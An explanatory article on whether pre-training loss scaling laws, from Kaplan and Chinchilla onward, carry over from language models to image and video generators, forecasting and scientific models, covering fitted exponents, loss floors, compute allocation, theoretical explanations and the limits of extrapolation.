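# Do pre-training loss scaling laws transfer to generative vision, time-series and scientific machine learning?

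## Pre-training scaling laws and what it means for one to transfer

A pre-training scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error after its general training to the resources used in that training. The main resources are the size of the network, the amount of data, and the number of arithmetic operations that the two require. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and then use it to plan a large one. The best-known laws describe language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers have since fitted similar formulas to image and video generators, forecasting models, and scientific systems such as weather emulators, and they disagree about how much of the language result holds there. They disagree partly because "transfer" can refer to at least four different properties of a law.

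### Loss, power laws and the floor

Training begins with a loss function, a formula that turns the gap between a network's output and the data into a single number. A program called an optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters (also called weights) in small steps that reduce the loss. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to fitting a line or curve through data points, but with far more parameters.

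Pre-training is the long first stage of training, on broad data, before a model is tuned for any particular task. During pre-training, a language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The pre-training loss is the average over a large amount of text. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because most sentences have several reasonable continuations.

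As resources grow, the loss falls along a curve that has the same general form in many experiments:

L = E + k / R^α

Here R is a resource (parameters, data or compute), k is a constant, α is the scaling exponent, and E is the loss floor, which no amount of the resource removes. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. It follows a power law, so multiplying the resource by a fixed factor multiplies the reducible loss by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.3, each tenfold increase in the resource halves the reducible loss. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line whose steepness is the exponent.

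The line is straight only if the researcher has subtracted the right floor, which is itself an estimate because nobody has trained a model with unlimited resources. If the estimate is too high, the line bends downward and the exponent looks large, and if it is too low, the line flattens out. The power law also holds over only part of the curve. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, describes a typical curve as starting near the loss of random guessing, then following the power law for a stretch, and finally levelling off at the floor. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a "local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem.

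### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Villalobos dates the modern study of these laws to 2017, when Hestness and colleagues found power laws in dataset size in several domains. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues studied language models in detail in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.076 in parameters when only model size limited it, 0.095 in tokens when only data did, and 0.050 in compute when compute was allocated optimally. In the first case, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

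These formulas had no minimum loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, but they saw no sign that their models were getting near that limit. They also concluded that the best model size should grow as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice the data. Many developers went in that direction. By early 2022, several of the largest models, with 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

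Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reversed this advice. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The loss surface L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β gives the loss of a Transformer with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor of the text. A / N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained Transformer that has only N parameters, and B / D^β is the further loss from stopping after D tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though other researchers have since disputed and refitted them.

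The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the surface is now known by that name. For this model, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4 / 4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7 / 2,520, or 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. At that loss, the model gives the token that actually comes next a typical probability of about 14 percent, compared with 18 percent at the floor.

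So the floor makes up 87 percent of Chinchilla's loss. Halving the other two terms would take 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the data, or about 90 times the compute, and would lower the total loss only from 1.94 to 1.81. A small change in total loss can therefore reflect a large change in reducible loss. The size and origin of the floor also differ between domains. In a diffusion model, a generator that learns to undo noise added to data, part of the floor comes from the noise itself.

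The floor also explains most of the apparent gap between Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34. Kaplan's exponent describes how fast the total loss falls, while Chinchilla's describes only the reducible part. On the Chinchilla surface with unlimited data, the total loss falls with a local exponent of about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and about 0.06 at one billion, and Kaplan's figure lies between the two. Comparing an exponent from a weather model with one from a language model therefore requires first checking whether both fits include a floor.

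### Dividing a compute budget

A developer usually knows the compute budget before anything else. Training compute C is the number of FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, used in training. For each token, a Transformer uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters. Training N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues' full count of operations was within 10 percent of this estimate for every model they checked.

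With C fixed, a larger model means less data. Substituting D = C / 6N into the surface leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A / N^α + B (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the size term shrinks and the data term swells, so the loss has a minimum somewhere in between. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition at that minimum:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

The size term and the data term, each weighted by its own exponent, are equal there. Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal choice:

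N = G (C / 6)^a and D = (1 / G) (C / 6)^b, where a = β / (α + β), b = α / (α + β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β))

The allocation exponents a and b always add up to one. If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, so model size and data grow at the same rate and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. If α and β differ, the resource with the larger scaling exponent grows more slowly, and the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute. With Chinchilla's rounded constants, it rises by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute. Along the compute-optimal path, the reducible loss is also a power law in compute, with exponent αβ / (α + β), which is 0.15 for these constants.

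The table applies the surface to three ways of spending roughly the same compute. Gopher was DeepMind's earlier model.

| Choice | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Minimum of the surface (rounded constants) | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 0.108 | 0.132 | 1.93 |

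Gopher is four times the size of Chinchilla, but this does not make up for its having less training data. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0 percent. The last row shows that Chinchilla is more than twice as large as the surface's own optimum, yet its loss is less than 0.01 higher. Loss changes very little near the optimum, so small errors in measured loss, or in the rounding of the constants, can move the estimated optimum a long way. Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimate of the optimum is 40 billion parameters.

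They estimated the split in three ways. The first used the envelope of the training curves. They trained each model size for four different lengths, plotted loss against compute for every run, and noted which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. A power law fitted to those models gives a and b. The second used iso-FLOP profiles. They trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and plotted final loss against model size. For each budget, they fitted a parabola and took its lowest point as the best size, then fitted a power law to the lowest points. The third was the parametric fit, which estimates all five constants of the surface at once from the final losses and derives the split by the algebra above.

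| Method | a (model size) | b (data) | Tokens per parameter at 67 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 22 |
| Iso-FLOP profiles | 0.49 | 0.51 | 25 |
| Parametric fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 61 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | not comparable |

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter rests on the envelope and the profiles. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) established that the parametric fit gives a different ratio because the fitting program stopped too early. The rule only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train a small model on far more data than the rule recommends because a small model is cheap to run afterwards.

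Iso-FLOP profiles have become the most popular of the three methods, and their users now include the self-driving company Waymo and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. The method fits a symmetric parabola to a loss valley that is symmetric only when α equals β, a weakness that matters more outside text. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested the method on noise-free losses generated from known surfaces. It underestimated the best amount of data by up to 5 percent on the Chinchilla surface, and by up to 23 percent on a surface where α and β differed by a factor of three. The allocation exponents a and b were correct in these tests, so readers of a paper that reports only those would not see the error. But a and b were also wrong when the model sizes in each group were badly centred by an amount that changed with the budget. Czech and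 colleagues found that α and β differ more often in models that mix text with images or sound. For two published models of that kind, they estimated that the error would waste 8 and 10 percent of a large training budget.

### The loss surface and the loss landscape

The loss surface is different from the "loss landscape", which is the loss as a function of one model's weights. Chinchilla's loss landscape has 70 billion dimensions, and training adjusts the weights to find a lower loss. The loss surface has only two dimensions, model size and amount of data, and each point on it is the final loss of one training run. A scaling law describes how this final loss varies with model size and data, but not how the weights changed during training.

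A scaling law still depends on how well each model is trained, because a poorly tuned run ends with too high a loss. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, note that L(N, D) ideally means the loss of the best design of size N under the best possible training on D tokens, whereas in practice researchers try one configuration per point. They measured how much this matters in more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's setup on a large set of web text and got an allocation exponent a of 0.84. Counting the arithmetic in the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the optimiser's step size gradually rises, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the optimiser separately for each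 model size brought it to 0.50, which is Hoffmann's result. Over the same sequence, the best number of tokens per parameter, which had ranged from 8 to 1,536 depending on the budget, narrowed to between 14 and 16.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes part of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and to the small size of their models. But the warm-up and optimiser settings affect how well each model trains, and they account for about 0.2 of the drop in the exponent. An unusual split in a new domain may therefore reflect the data, or it may only mean that the small models trained badly. Most scientific models have not had the years of tuning that language models have had.

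### Four things that could transfer

The weakest claim is that the functional form transfers, meaning that the reducible loss in the new domain also falls as a power of model size, data or compute. The evidence is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and it is stronger when the line covers a wider range, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short one. Kaplan's trends spanned six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute. A fit over a single order of magnitude, with the irreducible loss chosen to make the line straight, is much weaker evidence.

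Reliable extrapolation is a stronger claim, because it concerns models that nobody has trained yet. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes fitting a power law with a floor to smaller runs, some with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, OpenAI used this fit to predict the final loss accurately. A domain can share the form and still not extrapolate reliably if the line bends beyond the last measurement. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend even in text, where the smallest and largest thirds of their data pointed to different best model sizes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) takes a fairly hopeful view, that the laws already appear at a few million parameters if the tuning is rigorous, but its conclusion also warns readers to extrapolate with care.

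Extrapolation is also why forecasters of AI progress follow this subject. Compute budgets are easier to project several years ahead than research ideas, and forecasters can use a law that extrapolates to predict loss from a projected budget. If such laws hold only for text, this method is of little use for forecasting AI progress in weather prediction, biology or robotics.

The split between model size and data could transfer as well. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off in other kinds of data, and found nearly the same split when they repeated the iso-FLOP analysis on a web-text collection (a = 0.50) and on computer code (0.53). The rule that size and data should grow at equal rates depends only on α and β being equal, but the figure of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the coefficients A and B and on what counts as a token. An image patch or a grid cell of the atmosphere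 is not comparable with a word fragment. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) showed the difference between the two claims in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* by altering the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant across compute budgets, whereas adding a fixed number to every count made it vary with the budget. The derivation also relies on C ≈ 6ND, which fails for networks that use each parameter several times per data item.

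Finally, the constants could transfer, meaning that they keep the same values across domains. This is hardly possible for E, A and B, because they carry the units of the loss and the data. Kaplan and colleagues remarked that even within text their coefficients depended on the vocabulary and had no fundamental meaning. The exponents have no units, so they can be compared across domains. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic mechanisms fix the exponents in current language models, while the coefficients vary with data and architecture. If they are right, a different kind of network trained on a different loss could have different exponents for reasons unrelated to its data.

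## The case for a general law

The argument for a general law is that power laws come from the structure of natural data, of which text is only one example. Early evidence already covered several kinds of data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks to translate German into English, predict the next word or character of a text, name the object in a photograph, and transcribe speech. For each task they used subsets of the training data that roughly doubled in size, across two to three orders of magnitude, and at every size they searched for the network that made the fewest errors on held-out data. The work used the equivalent of about 50 years on one graphics processor.

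Error fell as a power law of the amount of data in all four tasks. The exponent was 0.066 for predicting words and 0.094 for predicting characters, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.31 for photographs. Halving the error takes about nine times the data with an exponent of 0.31 and nearly 40,000 times with 0.066. These fits have no floor, which makes the exponents for text look small, as it did Kaplan's. Villalobos notes that theorists had mostly predicted exponents of one half or one, and Hestness and colleagues had no explanation for the smaller values.

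The team found that the exponent hardly depended on the network. Two quite different designs for predicting words had exponents within one percent of each other, as did two speech systems. Changing the optimiser for the character models moved the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. A better design lowered the whole curve without changing its steepness, as one would expect if the steepness came from the data. But the exponent did depend on how error was measured. For the same image task and photographs, it was 0.31 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.49 when any of its first five guesses could be right. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, adds that work of this type ran no statistical tests and compared no rival formulas, and so rates the power law as no more than a good candidate.

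### One design, several kinds of data

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted the same formula, a floor plus a power law, once for model size and once for compute. They used one design, a Transformer that predicts each token from the tokens before it, and trained it on web images, video clips, images paired with captions, and computer-generated maths problems. Each image became a sequence of colour values, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels was 3,072 tokens long. A video clip was 16 frames, each compressed to 256 codes.

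| Data | Exponent in model size | Exponent in compute | Floor (model-size fit / compute fit) | Growth of best model size with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 3.12 / 3.13 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 by 16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 2.64 / 2.64 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 2.20 / 2.21 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.01 / 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Maths problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.14 | 0.69 |
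| Text (earlier results) | 0.070 | 0.048 | none | 0.73 |

The text row has no floor because the team could not meaningfully estimate one, so its exponents describe the total loss and cannot be compared with those in the other rows. The Chinchilla surface does have a floor, and its compute exponent for text is 0.15, within the range of 0.10 to 0.19 that Henighan and colleagues found for images, video and maths. This is good evidence that text is not a special case, although the two teams tuned their models differently.

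Halving the reducible loss takes about 38 times the compute at an exponent of 0.19 and about 1,000 times at 0.10. Both values come from the same collection of photographs at different resolutions, so changing how the data is prepared can change the exponent substantially.

For images, the model-size fit and the compute fit gave almost identical floors, which suggests that the floor was a real feature of the data and not just a number that straightened the line. For maths, the two floors differ by a factor of two. The image fit also held unusually close to the floor. On 8-by-8 images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) of a floor of 602 nats per image, so the reducible part was around one percent of the total. In a test of a thousand individual 32-by-32 images, nearly every randomly chosen image followed its own power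 law with a floor, so the trend is not a by-product of averaging.

Henighan and colleagues concluded that the form of the law is largely independent of the data. They also reported that the best model size grew as roughly compute to the power 0.7 in every domain they tested, and called this exponent nearly universal. The exponent has held up poorly. It is close to Kaplan's figure for text, which Porian's group later corrected to 0.50. Henighan and colleagues counted operations the way Kaplan did, so the agreement between domains may come from the shared method. The power law in the loss has held up better. For example, *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reports power laws in both model size and compute for a generator that builds a picture from coarse to fine.

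### Why data might produce a power law

One explanation starts from geometry. A 32-by-32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, but almost no such list looks like a photograph. Real photographs differ in far fewer ways, such as lighting or camera angle. They lie on a thin surface, called a manifold, inside the much larger space of all such lists. The number of independent directions along the manifold is its intrinsic dimension, d.

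Suppose a network predicts well near examples it has already seen. If D examples are spread over a surface of dimension d, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes twice as many examples on a line and 2^10, or 1,024, times as many on a ten-dimensional surface. A network that joins the known points with straight pieces makes an error proportional to the square of the distance, and the loss is the square of that error, so it falls as D^(−4/d). The same reasoning applies to parameters, because a larger network can cut the surface into smaller pieces. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived an exponent of about 4/d for model size. An exponent of 0.3 would mean a surface of about 13 dimensions, and an exponent of 0.1 a surface of 40.

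A second explanation uses the spectrum of the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) works it out for simple linear models in four steps.

1. Split what the model has to learn into independent components and rank them from largest to smallest. Let λ_i be the loss that remains if the model ignores component i. The list of these values is the spectrum. For photographs, the early components are broad areas of light and dark and the late ones are fine texture.

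2. Assume that the spectrum is itself a power law, λ_i = 1 / i^(1+α). Bahri and colleagues measured spectra close to this form on shrunken images of handwritten digits.

3. A linear model with D examples has D equations, so it can determine at most D components. Assume that it learns the D largest.

4. The reducible loss is everything it has not learned, which is the tail of the spectrum:

L(D) − E = λ_(D+1) + λ_(D+2) + … ≈ ∫ from D to ∞ of dx / x^(1+α) = 1 / (α D^α)

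This is a power law in D with exponent α. If α is 0.3, the whole spectrum adds up to about 3.9. A model that has learned 1,000 components has 0.42 left to learn, one that has learned 10,000 has 0.21, and one that has learned 100,000 has 0.105. Each tenfold increase halves the remainder because there are always more small components to learn. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives the same reason, that power-law data has no natural cut-off, so modelling more of it always helps.

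The third step is a simplification, since a model trained on a finite sample does not learn exactly the largest components. Bahri and colleagues removed the assumption with a technique from statistical physics and got the same exponent. They also connected the spectrum to the geometry. On a surface of dimension d, the spectrum of a smooth function must fall at least as fast as 1 / i^(1+t/d), where t measures how smooth the function is. If it falls at exactly this rate, α is t/d, so the exponent is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

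A third explanation replaces components with skills. A language model has to learn many separate skills, and some are needed much more often than others. Closing a bracket matters on almost every page of code, for example, while the rules of an obscure card game rarely matter. Suppose the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1 / k^(1+a), and the model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the remaining loss is the total frequency of the rest, which is the same tail sum as before and falls as n^(−a). If every skill takes up a similar number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−a). Bahri and colleagues point to a solvable 2021 model by Marcus Hutter in which learning curves are power laws because features follow Zipf's law, the power law of word frequencies.

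The spectral and skills arguments imply different relations between the exponents for model size and data, which experiments can check. In the linear models of Bahri and colleagues, the two exponents are equal, which would make model size and data grow at the same rate under a fixed budget. In the skills argument, a model learns a skill only after it has appeared several times in the training data. D examples cover only the skills down to about rank D^(1/(1+a)), where a is the exponent for model size, so the loss falls more slowly with data than with model size, with an exponent of a / (1 + a). For Chinchilla's size exponent of 0.34, the spectral argument implies a data exponent of 0.34 and the skills argument implies 0.25. The fitted value of 0.28, which is disputed, lies between the two.

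### Changing the data and predicting the change

If the exponents come from the data, researchers should be able to predict how a known change to the data will change the scaling law. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, where they divided changes into those that keep all the information in the data and those that destroy some of it.

Han and colleagues altered inputs in ways that can be undone exactly, so no information is lost. They multiplied the inputs by a random invertible matrix or passed them through a fixed invertible network. They argue that the floor and both exponents must stay the same, because any predictor for the original data predicts the altered data equally well once it reverses the change. In their experiments on text, images and speech, the curves for altered and unaltered data nearly coincided. However, the argument is a proof only about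 what an ideal predictor could achieve. Encrypting a text also keeps all the information, yet nobody would expect a Transformer to learn from encrypted text at the usual rate. The result therefore holds for mild changes that training can cope with.

For alterations that lose information, they define the information resolution ρ. It is the share of the information about the target that survives, so ρ = 1 means that nothing is lost. Their modified loss surface is:

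L(N, D, ρ) = E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ + A / N^α + (B / D^β) ρ^(−ν)

In this formula, lost information raises the floor by κ(1 − ρ)^μ, which no amount of data can make up for, and multiplies the data term by ρ^(−ν), so the model needs more examples to reach the same precision. Earlier formulas for poor-quality data included only the second effect and predicted the same floor however bad the data was.

Han and colleagues' main test used hospital records. They added noise to patients' vital signs and predicted the scaling law for forecasting deaths in hospital. They also used a law fitted on general web text to predict the law for hospital discharge summaries, which have a smaller vocabulary and many stock phrases. To estimate ρ for the summaries, they compared how much a standard file compressor shrinks each set of text.

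| Test | ρ | Measured data exponent | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs, light noise | 0.75 | 0.284 | 0.296 | 4% |
| Vital signs, medium noise | 0.50 | 0.244 | 0.251 | 3% |
| Vital signs, heavy noise | 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.182 | 6% |
| Web text to discharge summaries | 0.54 | 0.325 | 0.321 | 1% |
| Photographs, noise | 0.75 | 0.252 | 0.277 | 10% |
| Photographs, coarser pixels | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.225 | 14% |

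Han and colleagues report an error within 3 percent, but this holds for only two of the six tests, and the error on the photographs is much larger. In the hospital tests, they estimated the constants for each noise level from the other noise levels on the same records, so the predictions stayed close to the data used to fit them. For the discharge summaries, three ways of estimating ρ gave 0.71, 0.57 and 0.54, and the headline figure uses the one that came closest to the measured result.

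The formula also does not itself lower the exponent. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, for any fixed ρ the factor ρ^(−ν) changes the coefficient B but not β. The drop in the predicted exponent from 0.296 to 0.182 must therefore come from refitting a simpler formula over a limited range, and it depends on how they did the refitting. The rise in the floor is the more solid part of the theory. For the discharge summaries, they predicted a floor of 4.00 and measured 4.41, while the older formulas gave about 3.4. These numbers need care, though, because the measured floor for heavy noise is 5.14 in the main results and 4.15 in the appendix.

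Han and colleagues state that their method does not carry a scaling law from text to images, because no natural transformation turns one into the other and the losses are probably not comparable. This is the most important limit for the question of transfer. The method supports the view that scaling laws change in an orderly way within one kind of data.

### Scaling collapse

A stricter test uses the whole training curve, whereas the usual fits use only the final loss. Researchers train models of several sizes, each for its compute-optimal length. For each model, they subtract the floor from the loss, divide the result by the reducible loss at the end of training, and plot it against x, the fraction of training completed. Every curve then ends at 1. If the curves also coincide before that point, they have "collapsed" onto one curve.

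The Chinchilla form predicts this, because the size term and the data term keep the same proportion at every compute-optimal point. Stopping at a fraction x of the training multiplies the data term by x^(−β) and leaves the size term as it was. The rescaled loss is then:

ℓ(x) = (α x^(−β) + β) / (α + β)

The formula does not depend on model size, so with Chinchilla's exponents any model would have a reducible loss 1.5 times its final value a tenth of the way through training and 1.12 times at the halfway point. The formula assumes a constant learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps). In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also proved a converse, that if the curves collapse, the lowest loss at each compute budget must follow a power law. On logarithmic axes, collapsed curves are copies of one curve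 shifted to different positions, and a line that touches every copy at the same point has a constant slope, as a power law does.

Real curves never coincide exactly, so Qiu and colleagues needed a standard for "close enough". They trained each model with five random seeds, which set the starting weights. The spread between seeds at one model size gives a noise level, σ, and the spread of the rescaled curves across all sizes and seeds gives a deviation, Δ. If Δ is no larger than σ, the curves differ no more between model sizes than between repeated runs of the same model.

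They trained Transformers with the same design as language models on sequences of image pixels and on records of chess games, and simpler networks on an artificial regression problem. With a constant learning rate, Δ was about equal to σ. When the learning rate fell towards zero during training, Δ dropped below σ for as much as the last half of the run. This drop is not very surprising, because dividing each curve by its own final loss forces Δ to zero at the end and cancels noise that persists through the later stages of a run.

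The more persuasive evidence is that the collapse fails when the scaling is wrong. For the chess models, the best amount of data grew as model size to the power 1.02. When the team used an exponent of 1.2 instead, the final losses got only slightly worse, but the curves separated clearly. Subtracting the wrong floor also spoiled the collapse. The main limitation is that the Transformers ranged only from about 10 million to 80 million parameters, less than one order of magnitude.

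Chickering, Lin and colleagues at Luma AI (2026) applied the test to image generators in *ABRA*. They trained text-to-image diffusion models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters. They deliberately overtrained the models, up to 400 image tokens per parameter, but for this test they used each training curve only up to 200, the ratio they had found to be best. Six rescaled curves fell roughly onto one. The team could compare Δ with σ only at 60, 120 and 250 million parameters, because they ran four seeds only for those sizes. After the first 15 percent of training, Δ stayed at or below σ.

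So collapse extends to a different loss and a different way of generating data, but the test was weak. Training loss in diffusion models is very noisy. Over 10,000 steps of the 250-million-parameter run, the variation between batches was four to seven times larger than the improvement in the reducible loss, and a large σ makes the test easy to pass. All three models passed, including the 60-million-parameter model that Chickering and colleagues had left out of their scaling-law fit as a clear outlier. Since the test did not detect a known outlier, it would probably miss smaller departures from the trend too.

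### Explaining an exponent after measuring it

A sceptic can object that these theories fit any measured exponent, because nobody has counted the data's dimensions beforehand. An exponent of 0.3 would imply 13-dimensional data, and an exponent of 0.1 would imply 40 dimensions.

In chemistry, for example, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data in the MIST family of models. The paper uses the data exponent to estimate the dimension of the data, which is about 7 if the exponent equals 4 divided by the dimension. It concludes from this low dimension that the models mostly lack coverage of the data. It explains the model-size exponent with a separate part of the theory by Bahri and colleagues, which covers very wide networks. But for deep networks, they predict an exponent of 1 in width. The number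 of parameters grows as the square of the width, so the exponent in parameters should be one half. An exponent of 1 in parameters applies only to linear models, and the paper assumes that its networks behave like one. If a paper can choose freely between the two regimes, it can explain almost any pair of exponents.

The objection does not apply to every test. In teacher–student experiments, one network generates the data that another learns from, so the researchers choose the dimension d. Sharma and Kaplan measured exponents close to 4/d in such experiments, as did Bahri and colleagues. The theory also predicts an exponent of exactly 1 when a small network has far more examples than parameters, or when a very wide network has few examples. Bahri and colleagues found values close to 1 for several real datasets, network designs and loss functions. They also found that merging the 100 categories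 of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images in a similar dataset changed it a great deal. This supports the idea that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task.

Most of these successes come from settings that differ from ordinary training. The networks that showed an exponent of 1 had about a thousand parameters or saw about a hundred examples. The most important test for transfer is to measure the dimension of a real dataset first and then use it to predict the exponent. Bahri and colleagues tried this on standard image datasets and reported that the relationship was "less clear" than in the teacher–student case. So the theory gives a good reason to expect a power law in a new domain, but it cannot yet predict the exponent without training runs in that domain.

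The theory also implies that the loss on some data should not follow a power law. If the components of the data shrank exponentially, the unlearned tail would too, and a modest increase in resources would remove nearly all of the reducible loss. Simulations of simple physical systems could plausibly produce data like this. Careful data selection can have a similar effect. Villalobos's list of exceptions includes a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues, in which the loss on some tasks fell exponentially with the size of a carefully pruned dataset. He also lists curves whose slope changes at points that were hard to identify from smaller runs.

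## The case that a power law is a local fit

The opposing view is that a straight line on logarithmic axes describes the range in which researchers measured it and is weak evidence of what happens beyond it. Many smooth curves look straight over two or three orders of magnitude, and studies outside language often cover less. The Transformers in the collapse experiments by Qiu's team differed in size by a factor of about eight, and Luma AI's image generators by a factor of 33.

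An invented example shows how much freedom a short range leaves. Suppose a team raises some resource R from 1 to 100 and considers two formulas for the loss:

L = 1 / R^0.1 and L = 0.276 + 0.724 / R^0.155

The first formula has no floor, while the second has a floor of 0.276 and a much larger exponent. Between R = 1 and R = 100 they never differ by more than 1.5 percent, which could easily be mistaken for noise. At R = 30,000, 300 times the largest measurement, the first predicts a loss of 0.36 and the second 0.42. The first formula reaches 0.42 at about R = 5,500, so the choice of formula changes the budget needed for that loss more than fivefold.

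*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found the same freedom in fits to real language-model measurements. It took four published scaling ladders (sets of training runs of increasing size) and fitted the five constants of the Chinchilla surface in the usual way, with a numerical search from 3,125 starting points. It then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute. Depending on the ladder, the most extreme of these fits disagreed by a factor of 14 to 146 about the compute needed for a given loss. Part of the gap arose because the search had stopped 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible fitting error. A better search does not necessarily close the gap, since two fits to artificial data within 1 percent of the lowest error still differed by a factor of 75.

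One of the four ladders comes from the Delphi language models. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (Marin Community, 2026), the description of one of these models, cites a report by the Delphi developers on scaling laws that extrapolate 300 times past the fit. The two results are compatible because one set of constants can forecast the large runs correctly even though others would have matched the small runs equally well and forecast the large runs wrongly. The successful extrapolation is still evidence against the most sceptical reading, because it shows that a language scaling law can hold far outside the range it was fitted to.

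### Too little data, power law, floor

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of training data. Hestness and colleagues divided it into the three regions that Villalobos describes: a nearly flat start, where the model does little better than guessing, then the power law, then the floor. Their floor includes error from mislabelled examples as well as true unpredictability, and they had seen it only in toy problems. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) describes the same three regions in a biomedical task.

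A simple formula with a flat start shows what this does to a measured exponent:

L(D) = L₀ / (1 + D / d)^0.3

L₀ is the loss of random guessing, and d is the amount of data at which the curve turns downwards. Far beyond d, the curve is a power law with exponent 0.3. At D = d the local exponent is only 0.15, and at a tenth of d it is 0.03. A team whose datasets run from a tenth of d to ten times d would measure an average exponent of 0.15, half the value it would find with much more data.

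A curve close to its floor also looks shallow if the team has not subtracted the floor. A small exponent can therefore mean either that the model has seen too little data to start learning properly or that it has little left to learn, and these lead to opposite decisions about collecting more data. Domains where every example requires a laboratory experiment could easily be in the first region. Domains whose targets are mostly noise could be in the last, which is one source of scepticism about large forecasting models. The region also depends on the measure. The Delphi developers note that strict test scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

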